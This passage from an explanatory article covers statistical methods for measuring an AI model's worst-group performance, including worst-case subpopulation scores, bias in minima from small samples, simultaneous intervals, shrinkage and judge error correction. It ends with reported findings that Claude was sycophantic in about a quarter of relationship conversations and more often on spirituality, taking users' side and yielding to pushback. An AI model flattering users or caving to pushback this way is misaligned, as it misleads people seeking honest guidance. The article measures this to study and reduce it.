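Training on the groups that showed the gap did not narrow it. The differences between the first four rows are smaller than the variation between training runs. But in 10 of 16 experiments, grouping by the second attribute alone led to worse overall test performance than ordinary training.

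This happens because these two methods change how much each group counts, but not the mix of cases within it. If the groups are men and women, at least 80% of the weighted training data still follow the pacemaker pattern, whatever the weights. If the groups are defined by both pacemaker and diagnosis, the methods can give more weight to the images that break the pattern. Most of those images come from one sex, so also grouping by sex improves the balance further.

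Alloula and colleagues computed how closely weighting by each set of groups could match the training data to the test data. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.53 without weighting and remained 0.53 with groups based on the second attribute. It fell to 0.11 with groups based on the misleading attribute and the correct answer, and to 0 when the second attribute was added to these. Models did better when the divergence was lower, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value.

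Dividing the useful groups further at random made little difference to training. Wrong labels did less damage than the results of Stromberg and colleagues might suggest. Even with half of the labels wrong, accuracy on the worse group was 74.1%, still higher than with ordinary training. One reason may be that there were four groups, so a label that was right half the time still carried information, whereas with two groups it would carry none.

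Alloula and colleagues knew the cause of the gap because they had built it into the data, but the developer of a chat assistant will rarely know it. They also studied only spurious correlations. Still, their result is a reason to look for causes before choosing groups for training. If an assistant is more sycophantic about relationships because users push back more often on that topic, training on pushback from every topic may help more than adding relationship conversations. The evaluator should still report the score for relationships, because users encounter the problem in those conversations.

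### A score without a fixed list of groups

An evaluator may not know which groups to list. Li and colleagues propose a measure that needs only a set of attributes Z, such as topic, language and prompt length, and a minimum share α of the population. The worst-case subpopulation score is the average over the worst-scoring share α. It covers every group of at least that size that the attributes can define, including intersections the evaluator didn't think of.

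In their definition, μ(Z) is the expected loss, or failure rate, among cases with attributes Z. A subpopulation Q holds at least a share α if the whole population P is a mixture

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′, where a ≥ α

and Q′ is the rest of the population. The worst-case subpopulation score W(α) is the highest average of μ(Z) over all such Q.

To find it, the evaluator can sort the attribute combinations from the highest failure rate to the lowest and average from the top until they make up a share α. Investors use the same tail average, under the name conditional value at risk, for the average loss in the worst share of outcomes. It can also be written as

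W(α) = the minimum over η of {η + (1/α) × E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)]},

where E is the average over the whole population. The minimum occurs when η is the failure rate at the boundary between the worst share α and the rest.

Suppose four equally common topics have failure rates of 5%, 5%, 10% and 40%. The mean is 15%. The worst half is the topics at 10% and 40%, so its failure rate is 25%. The worst quarter is the last topic alone, at 40%. The formula gives the same result for the worst half. With α = 1/2, the boundary is η = 10%, and only the last topic exceeds it, by 30 points, so W = 10 + 2 × (1/4 × 30) = 25%.

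An evaluator who doesn't want to choose α can instead set the highest acceptable failure rate and look for the smallest share α* at which W(α) is no higher than this limit. In the example, let the limit be 20%. For shares between a half and the whole, η is 5%, and

W(α) = 5 + (1/α) × (1/4 × 35 + 1/4 × 5) = 5 + 10/α.

This equals 20% when α = 2/3, so the model fails at most 20% of the time on any subpopulation that makes up at least two-thirds of traffic. Li and colleagues call α* a certificate of robustness, and a smaller α* is better. Two-thirds is a weak certificate, since the model could still fail in almost 22% of cases on a subpopulation with 60% of the traffic.

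The result still depends on which attributes the evaluator chooses. The calculation above treats all conversations on a topic as equally likely to fail. If every conversation counted as its own topic, the worst half could contain all the failures, and its failure rate would be 30% instead of 25%. Adding attributes can't lower the worst-case failure rate, for the same reason that splitting groups can't improve a worst-group score.

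### Estimating the worst-case score

With four topics, the evaluator can measure each failure rate directly. With many attributes, or continuous ones such as age, there may be only one test case for each combination, and a single success or failure says little about μ(Z). Li and colleagues estimate the score in two stages:

1. On one part of the test data, fit a model that predicts the loss from the attributes.
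2. On the rest, use the predictions to pick out the worst share α, and average the predicted loss there.

The predictions may be systematically off, so the method corrects the estimate by adding the average difference between actual and predicted loss in the chosen cases. If the model predicts a failure rate of 36% for the worst quarter but 41% of those cases fail, the correction adds 5 points. The parts of the data then swap roles, and the final estimate is the average of the results. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the corrected estimate has valid confidence intervals in large samples even if the predictions improve only slowly with more data.

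If the prediction model misses the pattern that identifies the worst cases, however, the method will pick the wrong group, and the correction can't fix that. The estimate will then tend to be too optimistic. Small subpopulations are also harder to assess, because the bounds Li and colleagues prove on the estimation error grow in proportion to 1/α.

In the warfarin experiment, the attributes were the patients' full records, including genetic markers and existing conditions. The experiment compared four kinds of model on data from 4,788 patients. Linear regression, the simplest, did about as well as the others even on the worst 5% of the population, which is an argument for using it. But all four models did badly there, with losses up to six times the average.

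Their other test used the satellite photographs from *WILDS*. Four classifiers had accuracies of 59% to 61% on photographs from the same years as the training data. A network trained with invariant risk minimisation had the lowest average loss. A model built on CLIP, a system trained on 400 million captioned images, had the lowest estimated worst-case loss on small subpopulations. On photographs from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model had the highest accuracy both overall, at 56% against 51% to 53%, and in Africa, the worst region, at 38% against 31% to 33%. The model with the best worst-case score was therefore also the most accurate on later photographs, but this was one comparison, and Li and colleagues had included the CLIP model because earlier work had found it robust.

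### Searching for hidden subsets

A search can also start from the errors of many models, without using any attributes. Working at MIT, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They questioned the common benchmark pattern in which models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on data from a new setting.

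One test used 1,800 models trained on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image shows anything abnormal. The models were then tested on 71,433 X-rays from a different institution. The correlation between their accuracy on familiar and new data was 0.85, so picking the model that did best on familiar data seemed a good way to find one that would work well at the new institution.

Their search method, OODSelect, starts from a record of which new images each model classified correctly. The researchers choose a subset size and give every image a weight between 0 and 1. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the weighted images as negative as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight near the chosen size. The researchers ran the search with some of the models and computed the final correlations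 with others.

| Size of subset | Found by search | Random images | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (42%) | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 40,000 (56%) | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 50,000 (70%) | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 (84%) | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), an MIT news article, reported that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. The 75% refers to the subset of 55,000 X-rays. Models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on these images, but a correlation of −0.46 is far from a complete reversal. The description fits the subset of 40,000 better, since the order of the models was almost exactly reversed there. "Worst" also means worse than other models, not that these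 patients had the lowest accuracy of any group.

The comparison columns show that image difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation, and selecting the most frequently misclassified images did not produce a similar reversal. Wrong diagnoses in the test data might still account for some of the selected images, because a more accurate model would disagree with a wrong diagnosis more often. Salaudeen and colleagues also found differences between the selected patients and the rest, including in sex, race, and how many had certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs.

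The size of such subsets varied. In CivilComments, the search found a subset of 25,000 of the 52,823 comments with a correlation of −0.96, but in PACS, a dataset of drawings and photographs, the largest clearly reversed subset had only 250 of 3,929 images. The reversal did not appear in general-purpose image-and-text models that had not been trained specifically for these tasks. On the X-ray subset, their correlation was 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because both sets of X-rays may have been equally new to these models, or equally familiar.

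### When the search finds noise

Someone who searches a chat assistant's errors usually has one model and a few thousand test cases, so chance is more likely to mislead them than in the X-ray study. Suppose an assistant fails in exactly 10% of conversations on each of 20 topics, and the evaluator tests 50 conversations per topic. Each topic will show five failures on average, but there is a 70% chance that at least one will show nine or more, a failure rate of at least 18%. The evaluator would then report a worst topic although all topics are equally bad. The risk grows with the number of attributes and combinations searched. In the extreme case, where any set of conversations can count as a group, the evaluator could select only the failures and report a group with a failure rate of 100%.

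The safest check is to find the group in one half of the data, write down the rule that defines it, and measure its failure rate in the other half. If the group in the example arose by chance, its expected failure rate in the other half is 10% again. Li and colleagues' two-stage estimator splits the data in a similar way. If there are too few cases to split, the evaluator can instead correct the result statistically for the number of groups searched.

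The check needs a rule that can sort new cases, but OODSelect produces a list of particular images. Testing the list on other models shows that many share the same pattern of errors on those X-rays, but a hospital can't use the list to identify which of its next patients belong to the affected group. Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe the subsets. The models suggested features such as frost or motion blur for wildlife photographs, but the researchers found the results inconsistent.

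## How far can a minimum from a small sample be trusted?

An evaluator who fixes the groups in advance, instead of searching for a bad one, still has to pick the lowest of several noisy scores. Suppose an assistant behaves well in exactly 90% of conversations in each of ten domains, and the evaluator tests 50 conversations per domain. The lowest observed score is about 83% on average. With 500 conversations per domain, it is about 88%. The true worst-group score is 90% in both cases, so a uniform assistant looks uneven, especially in the smaller test.

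### Why the minimum comes out too low

Suppose two domains each have a true score of 90%, and each test independently gives either 85% or 95% with equal probability. Each test is right on average. But the lower of the two results is 95% only if both are 95%, which happens a quarter of the time, so its expected value is 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × 95 = 87.5%. This is below 90% because picking the lowest score tends to select a domain that scored below its true value by chance.

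This holds for any number of groups and any true scores. The lowest observed score can't be higher than the observed score of the group that is truly worst. That group's observed score is right on average, so the minimum is on average either right or too low. If several groups have the same true score p and n test cases each, the expected minimum is approximately

p − c × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If every group has the same true score p and n test cases, the lowest observed score will on average be about c × √(p(1 − p)/n) below p. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far an observed score typically lies from the true one. The factor c grows with the number of groups and is about 0.6 for two groups, 1.2 for five, 1.5 for ten and 1.9 for twenty. With ten groups of 50 cases and a true score of 90%, the standard error is 4.2 points and the expected minimum is about 6.5 points too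 low. Halving this shortfall takes four times as many cases per group.

The error is smaller when the groups' true scores differ. If one domain has a true score of 60% and the other nine have 90%, the weak domain will almost always have the lowest measured score, so the minimum will be close to 60% on average. An evaluator therefore can't correct every minimum by adding the same number of points.

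The gap between the best and worst groups tends to be overestimated, because the highest observed score tends to be too high and the lowest too low. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) simulated groups that all had a true error rate of 10%, as part of *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a study of how automated moderation treats different languages. The table shows the average observed gap in percentage points.

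| Number of groups | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Even if a model is equally good for everyone, an evaluator who splits 2,000 cases into five groups of 400 would see an average gap of 3.5 points between the best-scoring and worst-scoring groups. With twenty groups of 100, the average gap would be 11.1 points.

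Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in six measures of disparity, including the gap and the ratio between the best and worst groups. When they divided 5,000 simulated people evenly into 5 to 150 groups, every measure overestimated the true disparity, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore appear less fair across languages than across age bands only because there are more languages.

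### Equal samples

Testing the same number of cases in every group prevents a group from being more likely to come last merely because its sample is small. Suppose nine domains have 500 cases each and a tenth has 20, and the model's true score is 90% in all ten. The small domain has about a 32% chance of getting the lowest score and a 39% chance of getting the highest. With equal samples, each domain would have about a 10% chance of coming last.

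When each domain has the same number of test cases, the mean over test cases is the macro average, which weights all domains equally. An evaluator who also wants the average score for real traffic must weight each domain's score by its share of that traffic.

The minimum is still too low on average, so each group also needs enough cases. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group with a 20% error rate when the usual rate is 10%. This number is roughly the same for 5, 10 or 20 groups. Detecting a 15% error rate takes about 800 cases per group. If the evaluator splits the results further, for instance into harmless messages that a system flags and harmful ones that it misses, each part needs that many cases.

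### Intervals that hold for all groups together

Suppose an evaluator tests 200 cases in each of six domains, and the assistant scores 93%, 92%, 91%, 90%, 88% and 80%. The average is 89% and the observed worst-group score is 80%. The 95% Wilson interval for the worst domain runs from about 74% to 85%. It contains every true score p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p.

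The textbook 95% interval is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error estimated from that score. After a perfect score, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on simulated and real evaluations and recommends Wilson intervals for small tests with yes-or-no results. These intervals can still be wide. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models lose sight of the user's goal when giving advice, found this fault in 8 of DeepSeek-V3's 35 responses to one family of prompts. That is a rate of 22.9%, with a Wilson interval from 12.1% to 39.0%. On the families where the model showed no such fault in 65 responses, the interval still extends up to 5.6%.

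A 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true score for a domain that the evaluator chose before seeing the results. With six independent intervals, the chance that at least one misses its true score is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, and the interval for the lowest score is more likely to miss than the others. Simultaneous 95% intervals are wide enough to give a 95% chance that all six contain their true scores.

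The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to get intervals that are all likely to contain their true values at once. The chance that at least one interval misses its true value is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. If each of six intervals misses with a probability of 5%/6, or 0.83%, the chance that any of them misses is at most 5%. Each interval then extends 2.64 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, and the interval for the worst domain widens to about 72% to 86%. This interval is valid even though the evaluator chose the domain for its low score, because the guarantee covers whichever domain scores lowest.

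The same intervals also put the true worst-group score between the lowest of the six lower limits and the lowest of the six upper limits, which is again 72% to 86%. But they don't show which domain is worst. The domain that scored 88% has an interval of 81% to 93%, so it could have the lowest true score.

The Bonferroni correction makes intervals about 35% wider for six groups and 54% wider for twenty. It allows for any dependence between groups, so the intervals are wider than necessary when groups overlap heavily. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes an alternative by Cherian and Candès, who use a bootstrap to get bounds for many subpopulations at once. A bootstrap draws new samples from the test cases, with replacement, to measure how much the results vary. If two groups share most of their cases, their scores rise and fall together across these samples,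 and the bounds can take this into account.

### Naming the group on one half of the data

Splitting the data protects against chance findings in a search for hidden groups, and it also works for a fixed list of groups. The evaluator picks the lowest-scoring group using one half of the data, then scores that group on the other half. The second score is right on average for that group.

Splitting the cases leaves a smaller sample for the estimate. If the worst of the six domains scores 80% on the 100 cases in the second half, the interval is about 71% to 87%, slightly wider than the Bonferroni interval from all 200. Halving the sample generally widens an interval by about 41%, so Bonferroni gives narrower intervals than splitting for up to about nine groups and wider ones beyond that.

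Splitting estimates the score of the group that scored lowest in the first half of the sample, which may not be the group with the lowest true score. If it isn't, its score in the second half will tend to be higher than the true worst-group score. The split estimate therefore tends to be too high, whereas the minimum from the full sample tends to be too low. An evaluator can swap the halves and repeat the procedure, and should be cautious if a different group scores lowest the second time.

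### Testing whether the groups differ at all

Before explaining why one domain is worse, an evaluator should check that chance alone would not produce the observed gap. Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test:

1. Pool the results of all cases, and deal them out again at random to groups of the original sizes.
2. Compute the best-to-worst gap in the shuffled data.
3. Repeat this many times.
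4. Count how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

In the example with six domains, the observed gap is 13 points. If the domains had the same true score, the average gap would be about 5.6 points, and a gap of 13 would occur less than once in 1,000 shuffles. The evaluator can report the difference of about 7 points as the excess over chance. When cases are clustered, such as many prompts from the same template, the evaluator should shuffle whole clusters, because otherwise the test treats near-copies as independent evidence.

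A non-significant result does not show that the groups are equal. With 50 cases per group, the test would often miss a group with twice the usual error rate. Sabadin and colleagues therefore advise reporting every group's error rate with its interval and number of cases, along with the observed gap and the gap expected by chance.

They advise against a bootstrap interval for the gap. A gap can't be negative, so when the true gap was zero, the bootstrap intervals in their simulations never contained it. When the true gap was 10 points, the supposed 95% intervals contained it only 64% to 76% of the time.

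Lum and colleagues explain a related failure with the variance between groups, which is easier to analyse than the gap. On average,

observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance,

where the sampling variance is the square of the standard error. In the example, the six scores have a variance of 22.4 squared points, of which sampling accounts for about 4.9. That leaves 17.5, a standard deviation of 4.2 points between the true scores.

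Subtracting the sampling variance once works for a single estimate, but not for a bootstrap interval. A bootstrap resamples scores that already contain sampling noise and adds a second round, so each resampled variance needs a subtraction almost twice as large. In simulations with 100 groups, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance 93% to 99.7% of the time with this larger subtraction, 0% to 68% of the time with a single subtraction, and at most 15% of the time with none.

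The correction can make an apparent difference between groups inconclusive. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared its true positive rate, the share of high earners it identified, across racial groups and across age groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by both race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero. The smallest racial group made up 0.9% of the test data and the smallest age group 0.1%.

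### Shrinkage

If a group has few cases and the evaluator can't collect more, the other groups can supply some information. Shrinkage pulls each noisy estimate towards a common value or towards the prediction of a model. In the simplest case,

estimate = B × common value + (1 − B) × observed score, where B = σ²/(σ² + A).

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the group's score and A is the variance between the true scores. If the group is small, σ² is large and the estimate stays near the common value. If the groups' true scores differ widely, A is large and the estimate stays near the observed score. The method is called empirical Bayes when the evaluator estimates A from the observed scores, as above. In the example, B is 4.9/22.4, or 0.22. The worst domain's estimate rises from 80% to 82%, and the best domain's falls from 93% to about 92%.

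The James–Stein estimator, from 1961, sets the amount of shrinkage in another way. With k groups, it multiplies each score's distance from a common value by

1 − (k − 2)/S,

where S is the sum of the squared distances, each measured in standard errors. If the result is negative, every group gets the common value. Had the evaluator fixed 89% in advance as the common value, S would be 22.9 and the factor 0.83. For three or more groups, the original estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the observed scores, whatever the true scores are. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, point out that a version for groups of unequal size still shrinks every group by the same factor, although large groups need less shrinkage. When samples were small, it often did worse than giving every group the overall mean.

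Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested empirical Bayes on four small language models. They drew small samples from question-answering datasets with 40 to more than 200 subgroups, where each subgroup was a model's results on one topic or task. They then compared the estimates with each subgroup's score on the full dataset. Over 1,000 repetitions, the empirical Bayes estimates had a 30% lower mean squared error on average than the observed scores. Their confidence intervals were 20% narrower, and most contained the true score at least 90% of the time. In large subgroups, the estimates stayed close to the observed scores. On the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, the observed scores were more accurate.

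Fogliato and colleagues shrank each score towards a regression prediction rather than one common value, using features such as the topic's description and the model's stated confidence. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024), Herlihy, Truong and colleagues built a regression for groups that combine several attributes. One of their evaluation sets had 5,000 diabetes patients, including 620 women over 80, only 6 of whom were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race or ethnicity had fewer than ten patients.

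Their regression estimates a group's score by adding an effect for each attribute and an extra effect for each combination of attributes. A penalty keeps the extra effects small unless the data strongly support them. If Spanish lowers an assistant's score by 3 points and law lowers it by 5, the regression first assumes that legal questions in Spanish lower it by 8, and adjusts that estimate if enough evidence contradicts it. The method was considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for small groups, and in some tests it beat James–Stein and empirical Bayes. An evaluator can also test whether a simpler model fits the data just as well, which helps identify the attributes behind the differences.

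SureMap assumes that each group's true score is the sum of a shift common to all groups, an effect for each attribute and an effect for their combination. It sets the expected size of these effects by minimising Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which estimates the squared error without needing the true scores. It can also use results from other organisations that evaluated the same model on their own data. Khodak and colleagues found that data from even one other organisation improved accuracy. Of the methods they tested, only the version of SureMap that used other organisations' data consistently beat both the observed scores and the overall mean.

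All of these methods aim for a low error over all groups, which may make the estimate for a truly bad group less accurate. Suppose the six-domain test had a seventh domain with ten cases, five of which went badly. With A at 17.5, a common value of 89%, and the same variance per case in every domain, B is 0.85 and the estimate is 83%. The raw score is 50%, with a Wilson interval from 24% to 76%, so the shrunken estimate lies above the interval. 83% is a good guess if the domain is an ordinary one that had bad luck, but if the assistant really fails half the time there, shrinkage has hidden the failure that the evaluation was supposed to find. With 200 cases and the same raw score, the estimate would have been about 59%.

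Statistical models that add up attribute effects can miss a bad combination in the same way. For the Face++ service in *Gender Shades*, adding the separate effects of skin colour and gender would predict an error rate of 5.9% for darker-skinned women, but the real rate was 34.5%. The benchmark had enough faces to measure that rate directly. With only six faces in the group, a penalised regression would have given an estimate much closer to 5.9%.

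Narrower intervals can still miss the worst group's true value. Fogliato and colleagues averaged coverage over all subgroups, and that average can be good even if the intervals regularly miss a few unusual groups. Shrinkage is useful for estimating many groups at once, but an evaluator should print the raw count and its interval next to each shrunken estimate.

### Evidence from clinical statistics

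Medical researchers face the same problem when they look for patients whom a treatment harms. Work from 2026 on intervals for selected groups comes largely from this field and concerns treatment effects and risk scores, so the exact figures may not carry over to language models.

When a group is picked because it stands out in a trial, its estimate is biased towards the extreme, and the usual interval contains the true effect less often than it should. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, correct for this by repeating the selection. They reweight the patients at random, which changes the estimates for all candidate groups together, apply the original selection rule again, and record how far the reweighting moved the newly selected group's estimate. The average movement over many rounds estimates the selection bias, and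 they subtract it along with a smaller correction for the group they originally reported. In simulations, this reduced the bias and improved the intervals' coverage. An evaluator could do the same by reweighting conversations and picking the worst domain again each time.

In a companion paper, *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, León and Anderson (2026) give a rule for when to report a bad group. They split the data in half at random many times and report the group only if the effect passes a threshold in both halves in at least 90% of the splits. They show that this is roughly the same as requiring the estimate to be at least 1.64 standard errors beyond the threshold. For example, if an acceptable score is 90% and a domain scores 85% on 50 cases, both halves would fall below 90% in only about 68% of splits, so the evaluator would not report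 the domain.

For one group, this rule gives a false alarm at most about 5% of the time. With ten independent groups exactly at the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. León and Anderson therefore raise the requirement to match how large the most extreme of all the estimates would be by chance, which is about 2.6 standard errors for ten independent groups. They also correct the estimate for everyone outside the selected group, because removing the group with the worst luck makes the rest look too good. Their bounds are exact in large samples if the selected group is clearly separated from the other candidates. When several groups are nearly tied, selection bias is largest, and the theory only limits how far off the bounds can be.

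In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared how well two models predicted deaths in 158 groups of intensive-care patients, and computed an index that rises with the difference between the models and with the group's death rate. Heart patients aged 80 or over had the highest index, 0.307, but this group of 581 was too small for a reliable finding. Among the groups where the models clearly differed, only the full group of 3,386 heart patients was large enough, and its index was 0.193. Three-quarters of the groups defined by one attribute were large enough, but none of the groups defined by three attributes were.

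His simulations show that a test can be very unreliable in small groups. With 25 patients and no true difference between the models, it gave a false positive in 60.6% of runs, although the large-sample formula predicted 29.2%. The formula matched the simulations more closely from about 200 patients. The 95% intervals were more reliable, containing the true value 91.4% of the time with 10 patients, 92.9% with 25 and 95.5% with 100. But these figures are for groups fixed in advance, and coverage would be worse for a group picked because its result was extreme.

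The order of the groups was also unstable. The correlation between the index in the test data and the difference between the models in separate validation data was only 0.032. Some disagreement was likely because the two quantities are not the same, but a correlation this close to zero is a reason not to treat a ranking from one dataset as settled.

### Comparing two models with different worst groups

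Suppose assistants A and B answer the same 200 prompts in each of six domains. A does worst on relationships and B on law.

| Domain | A behaves well | B behaves well |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 78% | 93% |
| Law | 82% | 88% |
| Each of the other four | At least 97% | At least 97% |

B's worst-group score is 10 points higher, at 88% against 78%. The two scores come from different prompts, so the evaluator can't compare them case by case. The interval for the difference is about 3 to 17 points before adjusting for the fact that the lowest scores were picked.

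A comparison within one domain can be more precise, because both assistants answered the same prompts. An unusually hard set of law prompts lowers both scores and has less effect on the difference. The evaluator only needs to count the prompts on which the assistants had different results. Suppose that on law only B did well on 16 prompts and only A did well on 4. B's advantage is 12 out of 200, or 6 points, with a standard error of

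√(16 + 4 − 12²/200)/200 = 2.2 points.

The interval is about 1.7 to 10.3 points. If the evaluator treated the paired results as two separate samples, the interval would run from −1 to 13, and the evaluator couldn't tell which assistant is better on law.

This paired difference gives a lower bound on the difference in worst-group scores, even though law is not A's worst domain. A's worst-group score can't be higher than its score on law. So if B beats A by 6 points on law, which is B's worst domain, B's worst-group score is at least 6 points above A's. By the same reasoning, the difference in worst-group scores can't be larger than B's advantage on A's worst domain, which is 15 points here.

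The evaluator doesn't know for certain that law is B's worst domain, but it makes no difference if relationships is worse, because B also beats A there. For a stricter claim, the evaluator can use simultaneous intervals for the paired differences in all domains that might be B's worst, or use half of the prompts to identify the worst domains and the other half to compare the assistants.

If A had scored 90% on law, B's worst-group score would still be 10 points higher, but B would be 2 points worse on law. The paired differences would then range from −2 to 15, so the evaluator could no longer use them to conclude that B has the better worst-group score, and would have to rely on the wider interval from separate samples. People who want legal advice might also reasonably prefer A.

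### When the judge makes more errors on one group

Intervals and paired tests deal with chance, but a model judge can be wrong in a consistent direction. Let θ be the true rate of a behaviour such as sycophancy. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of sycophantic responses that it marks as sycophantic, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of other responses that it correctly passes. The rate measured by the judge is then, on average,

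θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Suppose an assistant is sycophantic in 10% of conversations about law and 10% of those about relationships, and the judge catches 90% of the sycophantic conversations in each domain. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations about law as sycophantic, but 15% of those about relationships, perhaps because it mistakes warmth for flattery. The measured rates are 10.8% for law and 22.5% for relationships, so the judge's errors create a gap of almost 12 points.

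A judge's errors can also hide a gap between groups. If the true rate for relationships is 20%, but the judge catches only half of those cases and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the measured rate is 11.6%. A real gap of 10 points then appears as less than one point. Collecting more conversations doesn't help, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both domains, it can't create a gap, but it shrinks a real one, multiplying it by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (q₀ + q₁ − 1). With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, a true gap of 20 points appears as 15.

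*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity on responses that people have also graded, and then correcting the measured rate:

corrected rate = (measured rate + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For relationships in the first example, this gives (0.225 − 0.15)/0.75 = 10%, the true rate. But the correction requires separate error rates for each domain. If the evaluator used the average false-alarm rate of 8.5% for both, the corrected rates would be about 3% for law and 17% for relationships, and the false gap would grow from 12 points to 14.

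Estimating separate error rates requires many human grades. If 10% of conversations in a domain are sycophantic, people must grade about 200 of them to find 20 sycophantic ones. A judge that catches 18 of those 20 could have a true sensitivity from 70% to 97%. The corrected interval must include this uncertainty, and it becomes very wide when the judge is poor. In simulations where the judge was right only 60% of the time, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this correction produced intervals roughly ten times as wide as those from more efficient ways of combining the judge's grades with people's.

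Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the judge's error rates and the model's failure rate together, and use the human grades to rule out implausible error rates. One version of their method splits the data by how confident the judge was and lets the judge's accuracy differ between the parts. This version's mean squared error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best competing method. The same equations would apply to domains, but each domain would need its own human grades.

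*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents a method that looks for groups of comparisons in which a judge choosing between two responses errs systematically, then corrects the judge's decisions. On five benchmarks, the method reduced known biases and improved accuracy. Its guarantees are weaker for rare groups, where the judge's errors are also harder to estimate. An evaluator with a limited budget for human grading should therefore have a minimum number of responses graded in every domain, rather than draw one random sample from all traffic.

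## In which domains is sycophancy worst?

Assistants are unusually sycophantic when users ask about the people in their lives. Anthropic found this in real conversations with Claude, and *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) found it in simulated conversations with eight models. Researchers who test models with exam questions get a different list of worst domains, partly because they count different behaviour as sycophancy.

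### Nine kinds of guidance

Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations on claude.ai from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then selected conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do, such as whether to take a job, and excluded requests for facts or for opinions in general terms. This left 37,657 conversations in nine domains: health and wellness, career, relationships, personal finance, personal development, law, parenting, ethics and spirituality. A conversation that touched on several domains went into the most prominent one, so the groups do not overlap.

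A second classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It rated 25% of relationship conversations as sycophantic, compared with 9% of all conversations and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when asked.

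The table combines these rates with each domain's share of the conversations. The share for spirituality is ThePrint's figure from the first section, and the last column and bottom row are calculated from the other figures.

| Domain | Share of conversations | Sycophancy rate | Share of sycophantic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 12% | 25% | About 33% |
| Spirituality | Under 5% | 38% | Under 21% |
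| The other seven together | At least 83% | 5% to 7% | 46% to 67% |

Spirituality has the highest rate of sycophancy, at 38%. Anthropic chose relationships as the target for training because they had the most sycophantic conversations. Halving the rate for relationships would lower the overall rate from 9% to 7.5%, while halving the rate for spirituality would lower it by less than one point. But the worst-group rate would stay at 38% unless the rate for spirituality fell.

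A ranking by possible harm might differ from both. Anthropic found many high-stakes questions about law, parenting, health and money, including questions about immigration and medication doses. Some users said they had turned to an AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Flattering answers may do more damage in these areas than in conversations about horoscopes, even if they are rarer.

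### How much pushback explains

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in the other domains. Claude was sycophantic about twice as often when users pushed back (18% compared with 9%), so Anthropic names pushback as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations.

More frequent pushback can explain very little of the difference by itself, though. If the rates of 18% and 9% held in every domain, the rate for relationships would be 0.21 × 18 + 0.79 × 9 = 10.9%, and the rate elsewhere would be 0.15 × 18 + 0.85 × 9 = 10.4%. That is a gap of half a percentage point. The actual gap is about 18 points, because the other eight domains together have a rate of about 7%. (Both calculated rates are above the overall 9%, so the published figures can't all describe exactly the same conversations, but the discrepancy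 is too small to change the conclusion.)

Something else about relationship conversations must account for most of the gap. Claude may give in more easily when users challenge it on this subject, or it may take their side before any challenge. Anthropic suggests that pushback is harder to resist when Claude has heard only one side of the story. Testing this would require the sycophancy rate with and without pushback in each domain.

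### Retraining and the stress test

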